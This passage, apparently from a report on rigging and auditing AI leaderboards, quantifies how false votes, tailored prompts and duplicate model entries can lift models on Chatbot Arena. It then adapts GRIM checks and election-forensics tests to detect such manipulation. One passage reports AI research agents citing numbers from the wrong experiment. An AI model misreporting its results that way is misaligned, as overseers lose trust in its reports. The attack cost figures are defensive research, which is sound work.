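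This also shows how votes on other models help a target. When every pair of models meets equally often, a false vote for C over D cannot change the order of A and B, because it does not change either of their totals. It can only move C up or D down past other models. An attacker who wants to raise A through such votes therefore has to push down the models above it one by one, unless uneven pairings allow a faster way.

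Another known weakness of Borda counts is that an extra candidate can change the winner. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A and 45 prefer A to B, so B wins. A's supporters then nominate C, which everyone considers slightly worse than A. The 55 rank the candidates B, A, C and the 45 rank them A, C, B. A gets 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145 points and B gets 55 × 2 = 110, so A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

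### Strategic prompts and nominations

*Leaderboard Hacking* tested both weaknesses on about 100,000 released votes covering 55 models. It also tested how much a manipulator could gain by choosing prompts that suit the target model.

| Manipulation | Maximum added | Largest rise | How widely it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating scores each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
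| False votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Prompts in the target's best language | 10,000 battles | 15 places | Several models reached the top 5 |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Most rises were 1 to 7 places |
| Copies, then prompts | Both of the above | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

The 45-place rise is an extreme case. False votes moved more models by over ten places than combining copies and prompts did. Models just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move with votes or copies, because a small gain in score took them past several others.

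The figures for false votes assume that the attacker always recognises the models. In a separate test, the researchers identified most open-weight models with over 80% precision, but only 40% to 50% of their guesses were right for three OpenAI models, compared with 25% for random guessing. An attacker promoting one of those three would waste about half of the votes meant for it. The simple rule is to vote for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model. An attacker who always followed this rule would repeatedly prefer the worse answer, a pattern Arena could look for in its logs.

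Strategic prompting leaves no such trace, because each vote is honest, but it does change the mix of prompts. Adding prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and adding prompts in Scots raised Phi-3-medium from 46th to 32nd. Thousands of extra prompts in Scots would be easy to notice.

These language results are probably too high. The researchers copied existing battles in languages such as Hungarian and Scots instead of collecting new votes, and they accepted any language with at least 20 battles. Twenty battles contain only 40 answers, fewer than one for each of the 55 models, so a model can lead in a language because it won a single battle. Copying a lucky win hundreds of times makes it look like a real strength, whereas new votes from real speakers would be less one-sided. Models whose best language had fewer battles tended to rise further, which fits this explanation.

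Luck doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers repeated the test with groups based on whether a prompt involved creativity, mathematics, complexity or specialist knowledge, and models still rose up to 14 places. Those groups should contain many more battles than the Scots group. False votes in them would also be much harder to spot, since an increase in prompts about creative writing wouldn't seem unusual.

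A nomination would appear in the list of models as several entries with nearly the same record against every opponent. The copied model doesn't have to resemble the target, so an investigator who looked only for clones of the winner would miss the nomination. A change in other models' ranks is poor evidence by itself, because honest releases also change ranks. When the researchers removed one company's whole family of models from the data, other models moved by as many as four places. Removing the same number of battles at random produced some, but not all, of that movement.

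### How the cost grows with the arena

The main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, according to *Leaderboard Hacking*, so 10,000 false ones would have much less effect there. The researchers varied the size of their dataset from a quarter of the original to double, keeping the share of false votes at about 10%. The largest rise in rank stayed roughly the same, so the number of false votes needed for a given rise grows in proportion to the arena's size. For 5 million votes, 10% is 500,000. The researchers had to reuse old votes to exceed the original size, so applying the result to an arena 50 times larger is an extrapolation.

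Some arithmetic shows where the proportion comes from. Suppose a model has *n* votes against equally strong opponents and an attacker adds *m* false wins. Using the formula from the first section, its score rises by about

$$347 \times \frac{m}{n + m} \text{ points}$$

Raising a model's score by ten points would take about 30 false wins if the model has 1,000 votes and about 3,000 if it has 100,000. The number needed depends on the model's own votes, not the arena's total. This is why 696 votes could change the leader in an arena with 1.67 million, because the top two models had only about 14,500 and 20,000 votes. A newly released model has few votes, so a small number of false ones can move its score however large the arena becomes.

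Older models are also safer because manipulation of their scores is easier to detect. The number of false votes needed grows in proportion to *n*, but random variation in the number of wins grows only with the square root of *n*. A ten-point gain is less than one standard error for a model with 1,000 votes and about nine standard errors for a model with 100,000. An investigator who compared scores before and after would have little chance of noticing the gain for the model with 1,000 votes, but would almost certainly notice it for the model with 100,000.

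### Changing how votes count

The Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru have both used forms of the Borda count. Studies cited in *Leaderboard Hacking* found strategic voting and nominations in both countries, but the tactics seemed far less effective in Nauru. In Nauru's system, a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so an extra candidate near the bottom of someone's list makes little difference to the points at the top.

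*Leaderboard Hacking* adapts this harmonic scoring to arenas. It first ranks the models by their head-to-head results, then multiplies the wins of the model at rank *r* by

$$w = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

With β = 0, every win counts equally, as in the ordinary method. With β = 1, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. The researchers tested several values against their nomination attack. The last column expresses their measure of change from the original ranking as a number of pairs.

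| β | Largest rise | Average rise | Pairs of models that swap order, out of 1,485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | about 110 |

They prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average rise. There is a good case for 0.5, because in their results it is the only setting that reduces both the largest and the average rise, and it disturbs the honest ranking about half as much. However, the differences in the average are small enough that another dataset might reverse them. They tested the method only against nominations, so its effect on false votes is unknown.

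They propose countering strategic prompting by sorting prompts into groups, such as by language, and giving each group equal weight. Ten thousand extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without giving it more weight. They didn't test this, and one drawback is that if Scots counted as much as English, a handful of false votes in Scots could outweigh thousands in English. An arena would need to set a minimum size for each group or give small groups less weight. The Arabic speech arena avoided the problem by publishing a separate ranking for each dialect.

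### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed votes instead of adding them, looking for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader.

Trying every set of votes would take far too long, since there are 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes from 57,477. The method instead estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates the full ranking. This recalculation confirms every reported change, although a smaller set of votes might produce the same change.

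| Data | Removals that change the leader | Share of the data | Leader unchanged after random 1% removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 trials |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100 of 100 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100 of 100 |
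| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100 of 100 |

In Chatbot Arena, the two deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The paper is inconsistent about which of two GPT-4 versions led before the deletion, but it must have been GPT-4-0125-preview, because deleting GPT-4-1106-preview's losses could only have helped that model.

Those two votes are not necessarily suspicious, even though an AI judge also found them atypical. The method is designed to find surprising votes, and it would pick out votes like these in clean data too. A loss affects a model's score more when the formula gave the model a high chance of winning. If a strong model has a 90% chance of winning each battle, it will lose about one in ten even if every vote is honest, and those losses will be at the top of the list.

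In the basketball data, removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games also changes the top team. This is evidence that the top two teams were almost level, not that matches were fixed. Random removals better show how much the ranking depends on a few ordinary votes. Deleting a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes (about 575) left the leader in place 77% of the time, and deleting 0.1% did so 97% of the time.

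Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, is more robust because experts judged the answers. It also compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart. Ranks that allow for the margin of error are also somewhat more robust. In Chatbot Arena, 29 votes had to be removed, instead of two, to change which models shared first place.

If removing two votes can change the leader, adding a few false ones probably can too. A prediction market that settles on the exact order would then pay out on the rigged ranking. Arena could run this vote-removal check shortly before such a contract expires and, if the top two models are nearly tied, look more closely at new votes on them.

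## Checking whether published scores are arithmetically possible

In the simulations, the researchers knew which votes were false. An investigator usually knows much less and often has only a published table. Even then, the investigator may be able to tell that a number in the table could not have come from the data it describes. Psychologists have used tests for this for about a decade. The tests don't require the raw data or a null model of what honest data look like.

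### Averages that cannot exist

The best-known test is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced in *The GRIM test*. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. If 28 people answer, their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21, so if a paper reports 5.19, something in the report is wrong.

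Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. Most had no suitable averages or had samples too large to test, which left 71. Thirty-six of these contained at least one impossible average. Brown and Heathers requested data for the 21 most worrying articles and received enough to check nine, all of which had reporting errors.

The errors they could trace were ordinary mistakes. One team's spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, and several teams gave the wrong sample size because they hadn't accounted for excluded participants or missing answers. These nine may not be typical, since anyone who had invented data would have had good reason not to send it. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, also says that an impossible average is probably the result of carelessness and only rarely of dishonesty.

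GRIM gives false alarms when the tester misunderstands the data. In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average over several questions for an average over one. If each person answers three questions, the average can take about three times as many values, so the tester has to multiply the sample size by three.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes the same mistake in a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic had treated each attractiveness score as one rating when it combined two or three. When the ratings were counted correctly, some of the averages that had seemed impossible turned out to be possible.

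Rounding can also make a possible average look impossible. The same commentary counts two averages from a trial with 40 cancer patients per group, 5.67 and 5.77, as failures. But totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which can be rounded down to the published averages. Brown and Heathers let an exact half round either way, so both averages pass their test. The journal later retracted the trial over concerns about its data and p-values, but these two averages are weak evidence against it.

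### Checks on other statistics

**GRIMMER** extends GRIM to standard deviations. The squares of whole numbers are also whole, so their sum can take only certain values, and only some standard deviations are possible for a given average. GRIMMER is more sensitive than GRIM to rounding and to which standard deviation formula the researchers used.

**SPRITE** builds sets of answers that would produce the reported statistics, so a reader can judge whether any of them is believable. A set can be mathematically possible and still look absurd, for example if nearly everyone in it chose either the lowest or the highest point on the scale.

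**statcheck** recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used it to check about 250,000 p-values. Around half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. Some of these mismatches are probably false alarms. Validation studies cited in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* found that statcheck's specificity, the share of correct results it does not flag, is above 96%. At exactly 96%, a paper with 20 correct results would have a 56% chance of at least one false flag.

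Many of the inconsistencies are trivial. In *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, statcheck flagged 12 of 36 results from one type of test. Most seemed to come from bad rounding, typing errors or habits such as writing "p = .000".

### Seventy percent of 198 questions

The same arithmetic works for AI benchmarks, because a model gets a whole number of questions right. GPQA Diamond, a widely used and difficult science benchmark, has 198 questions. A model scores 69.7% with 138 correct answers and 70.2% with 139, so a single run cannot score 70.0%.

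Labs often run a benchmark several times and report the average, which makes more scores possible. Five runs produce 990 graded answers, and 693 correct answers out of 990 is exactly 70%. The table shows how many of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 each number of runs can produce.

| Runs averaged | Graded answers | Possible scores out of 1,001 | Share that the test rules out | Is 70.0% possible? |
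|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 199 | 80% | No |
| 2 | 396 | 397 | 60% | No |
| 3 | 594 | 595 | 41% | Yes, with 416 correct |
| 4 | 792 | 793 | 21% | No |
| 5 | 990 | 991 | 1% | Yes, with 693 correct |

To see where the test stops working, suppose a lab reports a score as a fraction *s* with D decimal places. The true fraction lies within half a unit of the last digit, so the number of correct answers out of N must satisfy

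$$N\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,10^{-D}\right) \;\le\; \text{correct answers} \;<\; N\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,10^{-D}\right)$$

This range is N/10^D wide. If it is narrower than 1, it may contain no whole number, in which case the score is impossible. A score chosen at random fails with probability about 1 − N/10^D. Once N reaches 10^D, the range always contains a whole number, so every score passes.

A percentage with one decimal place has three when written as a proportion, so the limit for this check is 1,000 graded answers. The limit is 100 for whole percentages and 10,000 for those with two decimal places. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a single run can't be checked even if its score has two decimal places.

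The check takes seconds on smaller benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points and the score from a single run must have an even digit after the decimal point. The shared top score of 79.2% is possible because it corresponds to 396 solved tasks. A score of 79.3% would mean the lab had averaged several runs, left out some tasks or made a mistake.

A score may fail this test because the tester has the wrong number of graded answers. A lab that scored 70.0% on the 198 questions might have averaged three runs, or dropped eight questions because of technical errors and got 133 of the other 190 right. The sensible response is to ask the lab how it calculated the score.

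The 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena shows how this check can raise a false alarm. It reports win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% on ArenaHard's 500 prompts. If every prompt ended in a win or a loss, win rates would move in steps of 0.2 points, and none could end in an odd digit. But ArenaHard's judge can also call a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the smallest step is 0.1 points, and every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

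Benchmarks also allow a simpler version of GRIMMER. When every answer is either right or wrong, the score and the number of questions determine the standard error. For 138 correct answers out of 198, the standard error is √(0.697 × 0.303/198), or 3.3 percentage points. If a lab reports 69.7% with a standard error of 1 point, it must have measured something else, perhaps the variation between repeated runs.

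### Scores that cannot occur together

Many machine-learning papers report several scores for the same test. A model that detects a disease in medical scans, for example, has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy). Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is the average of the two, weighted by the number of patients in each group.

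Accuracy must therefore lie between sensitivity and specificity. The numbers of sick and healthy patients restrict it further. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 100 positive and 900 negative cases. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, the model gets 80 + 810 = 890 cases right, so its accuracy is 89%. An accuracy of 86% also lies between the two, but it would require 400 of the 1,000 cases to be positive.

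*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this idea into a general check for 20 kinds of score. All 20 depend on two unknown counts, the number of positive cases and the number of negative cases that the model classified correctly. The software tries every possible value of one count and works out which values of the other would produce each reported score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of counts fits all the scores, the scores cannot have come from the stated test.

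The paper's own worked example fails this test. It has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, with an accuracy of 0.6801 and two other scores. Fazekas and Kovács list two pairs of counts that supposedly fit these scores, but both pairs give an accuracy of about 0.682, and no pair fits all three printed scores. The cause is probably a single mistyped digit, since 0.6821 would fit both pairs. The mistake is harmless, and these tests detect this kind most easily.

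Averaged scores are harder to check. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts called folds, test the model on each in turn and often average the results. Each fold has its own pair of unknown numbers, so trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Fazekas and Kovács instead use integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions. This version of the check handles only four scores: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two.

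They describe three medical applications:

- **Blood vessels in the eye.** They checked 100 papers on software that traces vessels in photographs of the retina. The retina fills a disc in each picture, and the area outside it, about 30% of the pixels, is easy to classify. Some researchers had counted those pixels and others had not. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method, and most of the papers had ranked models using scores that were not comparable.
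- **Premature birth.** Several teams had reported almost perfect predictions from a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative cases. Fazekas and Kovács tested one paper's scores against all 918 ways of dividing the cases into five folds, and none fitted. The scores did fit if the researchers had added artificial positive cases before dividing the data, which would have let near-copies of training cases into the test.
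- **Skin lesions.** Of ten highly cited papers, three did not give enough suitable information to test. Two passed, three had a few inconsistent results that may have been typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of those two had used an unusual weighting that explained its figures.

For premature birth, the test also helped explain the error. Another team had already reproduced 11 such papers and concluded that artificial cases were the likely cause. The arithmetic supported that conclusion for this paper, and nobody had to rebuild its model.

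Fazekas and Kovács say their test has no false positives, which is true only if the tester has described the experiment correctly. When Baygin and colleagues tested scores averaged over folds as if they came from one pooled dataset, the software reported an inconsistency, although the scores were correct. They recommend a separate verdict, "not assessable", for cases where the paper gives too little information or the test doesn't match the experiment. The retina papers, for example, often gave too little information for readers to tell which pixels the researchers had counted.

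### Real numbers in the wrong place

These checks would suit language-model scores well, since labs often report them to one decimal place on a few hundred questions. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software with 17 such tests, including some for tasks with more than two categories. But nobody seems to have used GRIM or these tests in a published, systematic audit of language-model benchmarks. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which detects scientific tables fabricated by AI, cites GRIM but uses a method based on likelihoods.

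The closest work is by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who examined numbers in research papers written by AI agents. They used a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 papers had passed an integrity check, and labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

An impossibility test would rarely catch a number copied from the wrong experiment, because such a number is usually arithmetically possible. Searching the files for the number doesn't help much either, since that approach accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers.

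Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number point to the right result. Of the 85 claims it approved, human reviewers could trace 78 to the right source. The program approved less than a quarter of the claims it checked, but the reviewers could also trace most of the rest, so failing this check is not evidence that a number is false.

The arena score that Meta advertised for Maverick in 2025 was likewise real but came from a different model, and no calculation using the score could have revealed the mismatch.

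### Why arena scores pass automatically

Arena scores are far too finely grained for GRIM. Suppose a model has *n* votes and wins about half of its battles. Changing one loss to a win raises its win rate by 1/*n*, and its score by

$$173.7 \times \frac{1/n}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx \frac{695}{n} \text{ points}$$

Arena shows scores to the nearest point. Every listed model has at least 1,000 votes, so changing one vote moves its score by less than a point, and almost any whole number near its current score is possible. One vote moves the score more for a model that nearly always wins or loses, but Arena's reweighting makes these changes uneven, so it would be hard to say which scores are impossible.

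GRIM can still test win rates from small samples. Audar won 91 of its 92 battles in the Arabic speech arena on one day, a win rate of 98.9%. With 92 battles and no ties, only 93 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible. An invented percentage would therefore probably fail the test, but someone inventing a record could just as easily choose a possible percentage.

An outsider can also check whether the columns of Arena's leaderboard agree by recalculating the published ranks and rank spreads from the scores and margins beside them. Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards for ten arenas, so an analyst could check years of them automatically.

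The analyst would have to allow for rounding, because it can make two separate intervals appear to touch. A mismatch that rounding doesn't explain would probably be a software or publishing error. False votes can't cause one, because Arena's software calculates the ranks from whatever votes it accepts.

### Recalculating a ranking from its votes

An analyst who has the released votes can do a much stronger check by running them through the ranking software and comparing the result with the published table. If the operator has released every vote and described the method fully, the two should match apart from rounding. A mismatch would indicate a software error, an undisclosed rule or a score edited by hand.

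An analyst can start with the 140,000 votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 that LMArena (2025) released. But the example program that LMArena supplies with its ranking software fits the basic Bradley-Terry formula, so its scores would not match Arena's default table even with the right votes.

An exact match requires several other choices to be the same. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller arena that copies Arena's method, lists some of them:

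- **Style control.** This adjustment has been part of Arena's default ranking since May 2025, and the analyst has to estimate its size together with the scores.
- **Regularization.** Arena's software adds a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme, and its strength affects the result.
- **Excluded battles.** Arena ranks battles with web search separately. When the smaller arena followed this rule, it kept only 795 of the 1,291 accepted votes from its first stage.

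The analyst also has to decide what to do with votes for "both are bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out of its calculation, and an analyst who counts them as ties will get different scores. A small mismatch is therefore more likely to come from one of these choices than from tampering.

The larger obstacle is missing votes. With only the fraction that Arena releases, an outsider can estimate its current scores but not reproduce them. Suppose a model has *M* votes behind its published score and Arena releases a random *m* of them. For a model that wins about half of its battles, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is roughly

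$$347.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{M}}$$

With 2,000 of 20,000 votes released, the formula gives 7.4 points, so a gap of up to 14 points would be unremarkable. The check could easily miss an error of that size in the published score. If all 20,000 votes are available, the formula gives zero and the check is exact. The estimate assumes the released votes are a random sample. If Arena released only votes from certain months, a change in the prompts could produce a larger gap.

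Smaller arenas could offer the exact check more easily. The Arabic speech arena's votes and rules are open to inspection, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking with and without the suspicious votes to test the operator's decision to keep them.

### Correct arithmetic from false votes

Reproducing a ranking confirms that the operator added up the votes correctly, but not that the votes were honest. In the simulation where 696 false votes lifted Gemini to first place, anyone who repeated the calculation with those votes would also have ranked Gemini first.

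Arithmetic checks also cannot detect selective submission. The published variant did receive its votes, so recalculating its score will give the same inflated result. The withdrawn variants would reveal the problem, but they appear in neither the table nor the released data.

A recalculation can produce a prediction for every pair of models, and an analyst can compare it with the votes on that pair. But honest votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. They suggest that such versions differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote.

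Their correction for this effect predicted new votes better but barely changed the leaderboard's order. The effect matters more to a forensic analyst, because a new version of a model that beats the old one by more than the two scores imply could look like the target of a rigging campaign. The analyst would need to compare the pair with other pairs of closely related models before treating the result as suspicious.

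## Looking for anomalies in the distribution of votes

An arena's arithmetic can be correct even when some of its votes are false, so an investigator also has to look at how the votes are distributed. False votes may be concentrated on certain days, against certain opponents or in certain languages. Election researchers have looked for similar patterns in polling-station returns, and economists have done so in sport. Some of their tests work much better than others, and only some have an equivalent in an arena.

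### Counting digits

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. If $100 doubles every year, the balance takes twelve months to get from $100 to $200 but only seven to get from $200 to $300, so more of the monthly statements begin with 1 than with 2. Benford's law gives the frequency of each first digit *d*:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of first digits are 1 and 4.6% are 9. Second digits are distributed more evenly, from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, with a mean of 4.187. Large departures from these frequencies can expose invented financial accounts, and some bloggers and political scientists have used them to look for invented election results.

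First digits don't work well for detecting election fraud. If two evenly matched candidates compete in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, their totals will most often begin with 4, 5 or 6, even if the election is honest. Some researchers therefore switched to second digits. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tested this on simulated elections with 1,000 districts each. In the rigged elections, they moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. They then compared each candidate's average second digit with 4.187, the average Benford's law predicts, using a threshold that should have flagged only 1% of honest results.

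| Simulated districts | Honest results flagged | Rigged results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Different sizes | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |

When the districts were the same size, the test flagged honest results more often than rigged ones. When district sizes varied, it was only 1.2 times as likely to flag a rigged result as an honest one. Deckert and colleagues compared its success rate to a coin toss.

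The test did no better on a real case. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the presidential runoff of November 2004 after an official testified that 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovich had appeared in the public count but not on the president's computers. The rerun in December was much cleaner. The average second digit of Yanukovich's county totals was 4.37 in November and 4.28 in December. With 755 counties, the standard error is about 0.10, so neither figure differs significantly from 4.187, the mean expected under Benford's law.

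Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, objected that the simulations did not resemble real elections and that the researchers had applied the test to the wrong level of data. The second objection is fair for Ukraine, because Mebane's version of the test uses precinct counts and the Ukrainian figures were county totals. But even Mebane called the test's usefulness an open question.

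*What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) proposes a digit test with a better rationale. It checks whether all last digits are about equally common, as they should be in honest counts. Officials who make up totals may round them to end in 0 or 5, or avoid repeated digits such as 77 because those don't look random.

These digit tests are not much use for an arena. Arena scores lie in a narrow range, so most of them begin with 1. Their zero point is also arbitrary, so Arena could add 37 points to every score, changing the last two digits of each, without affecting the ranking. Last digits can reveal made-up totals, but a vote rigger casts individual votes, and Arena's software computes the totals.

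### Turnout and support

Stuffing a ballot box raises both turnout and the favored party's share of the vote. Suppose 600 of a polling station's 1,000 voters turn out, and 300 of them choose the leading party. If officials add 200 false ballots for that party, turnout rises from 60% to 80% and the party's share rises from 50% to 62.5%. When this happens at many stations, those with unusually high turnout also have unusually high support for the leading party.

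*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov et al., 2012) plotted turnout against the winner's support in 11 countries. In most of them, the districts formed a single cluster. In Russia and Uganda, the cluster stretched towards high turnout and high support, and a second one appeared near 100% on both. The paper then simulated elections with different amounts of fraud to find which best matched the real results. The best match for Russia had ballot stuffing in 64% of districts in 2011 and 39% in 2012. The best match for Uganda had it in 49% of districts, and those for the other countries had it in close to zero.

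These estimates assume that honest turnout and honest support each follow a bell curve, which isn't always true. In Canada, the winning Conservatives got 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and over 40% in most other provinces, so the plot has two clusters. In Finland, a radical campaign brought out extra voters, which can also make turnout and support rise together. The method still found almost no fraud in either country. The second Russian cluster is much harder to explain without fraud. In 2011 it contained about 3,000 districts, with more than two million eligible voters, where practically every vote went to the ruling party.

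*Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) reports signs of ballot stuffing and voter rigging in Turkey, and concludes that this manipulation decided the result. Showing that manipulation decided the result is harder than showing that it occurred, because it also requires an estimate of how many votes were false.

In an arena, the equivalent of turnout is the share of a model's battles that end in a vote. Suppose that share is normally half, so 500 of a model's 1,000 battles end in a vote. If an attacker adds 696 battles and votes for the model in all of them, the share rises to 1,196 of 1,696, or 71%, and the model's win rate rises with it. Only Arena can run this test, because its public data omit abandoned battles. The test would miss an attacker who votes in every battle, because that would raise every model's share slightly.

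### Too many round percentages

In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) looked for signs that officials had aimed for a particular number. They examined seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. In each, they counted the stations where turnout or the leader's vote share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole percentage.

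Some stations will report a whole-number percentage by chance, especially small ones. To find out how many, the researchers simulated each election 10,000 times, keeping every station's size and average behaviour but letting each voter decide independently. The real counts of such stations in 2000 and 2003 were within the range expected by chance. From 2004 onwards, they were higher than in any simulation, by about 1,000 stations in most elections and nearly 2,000 in 2008.

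Several checks support the conclusion that this was fraud. The excess was concentrated above 70% and was largest at multiples of five, such as 75% and 80%. Half percentages, such as 80.5%, showed no excess, and neither did elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. Tired officials rounding their ballot counts could not easily have produced the pattern, because Russian polling stations report numbers of ballots, and a round percentage usually requires a number that isn't round.

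Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions. When Kobak and colleagues removed those regions, the cluster near 100% turnout and support disappeared too. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone. But the number of suspicious stations doesn't show how many votes were false, since some dishonest stations will report percentages that aren't round, and some ballots at suspicious stations will be real.

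An arena has no direct equivalent, because its software calculates the percentages and no official has a target to report. A bettor who rigs votes, however, has the first-place model's score as a target.

### The eighth win

People also cheat when a small change in a result brings a large reward. In 1846 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet found too many French conscripts just below 1.57 metres, the army's minimum height, and too few just above it. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) applied the same idea to sumo wrestling.

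A sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Each extra win is usually worth about three places in the official ranking, but the eighth is worth about 11 because it turns a losing record into a winning one. If every bout were a fair coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In records from 1989 to 2000, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Wrestlers who needed to win on the last day to reach eight did so about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

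Wrestlers who needed a win might have tried harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort wouldn't produce. The next time the same two met, the one who had needed the win did about seven points worse than expected, as if returning a favour. In the meeting after that, results returned to normal. The extra wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were investigating match-fixing. Two former wrestlers had also publicly named others as corrupt or honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual, but the supposedly honest wrestlers showed no significant change.

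An arena could run a similar test around the deadlines of prediction-market contracts. It would compare a contender's win rate just before a contract settles with its win rate just afterwards, when a bettor no longer has a reason to cast false votes. Effort is less of a problem here than in sumo, because a deadline doesn't change how well an unchanged model performs. Labs may release new models before a deadline, though, so the comparison would have to account for different opponents.

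Suppose Arena did this for twelve monthly contracts, with 500 votes on the day before each deadline and 500 on the day after. If the contender's honest win rate is near 50%, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average of about 27 false wins per contract. Testing a single contract would require about 110 false wins for the same chance of detection. The test needs only the time of each vote and the deadline, and it looks for manipulation with a specific motive, so a positive result would be harder to dismiss as coincidence.

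### Comparing wins with predictions

Beber and Scacco mention another family of election tests, which compare vote counts with predictions based on earlier elections or on what is known about a district's voters. This approach suits an arena well because the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts the outcome of every battle.

The analyst first sorts a model's votes into groups, such as all its votes on one day, against one opponent, in one language or on one cluster of similar prompts. If the formula gives the model a probability *p* of winning each battle in a group, the expected number of wins is the sum of those probabilities. The difference between actual and expected wins is called the residual. Dividing it by its standard error gives

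$$z = \frac{\text{actual wins} - \sum p}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}$$

With honest, independent votes and correct predictions, *z* would be above 3 or below −3 only about 0.3% of the time.

False votes also affect the predictions that analysts compare them with. Fitting the strengths makes each model's weighted total of predicted wins equal its weighted total of actual wins, so false wins raise both totals and the overall residual is still zero. An analyst who uses the fitted scores can therefore find only unevenness, such as too many wins on one day or in one language. To test whether the total is too high, the analyst needs predictions based on votes that the attacker didn't influence, such as votes from before the attack.

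### 696 false wins in a day or in three months

Suppose a model wins 55% of 20,000 honest votes over three months and an attacker adds 696 false wins, the number that put a Gemini model first in an earlier simulation. The model would have won 55% of those extra battles anyway, so the excess is 696 × 0.45, or about 313 wins. If *n* honest votes fall in the same period as *m* false ones, then

$$z = \frac{m(1-p)}{\sqrt{(n+m)\,p(1-p)}}$$

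If the attacker casts all 696 votes on a day with 500 honest ones, the model wins 971 of 1,196 votes, or 81%. The standard error is 17.2 wins, so the excess over the predicted wins is about 18 standard errors. Even if the analyst includes the false votes when fitting the predictions, *z* falls only to about 17.

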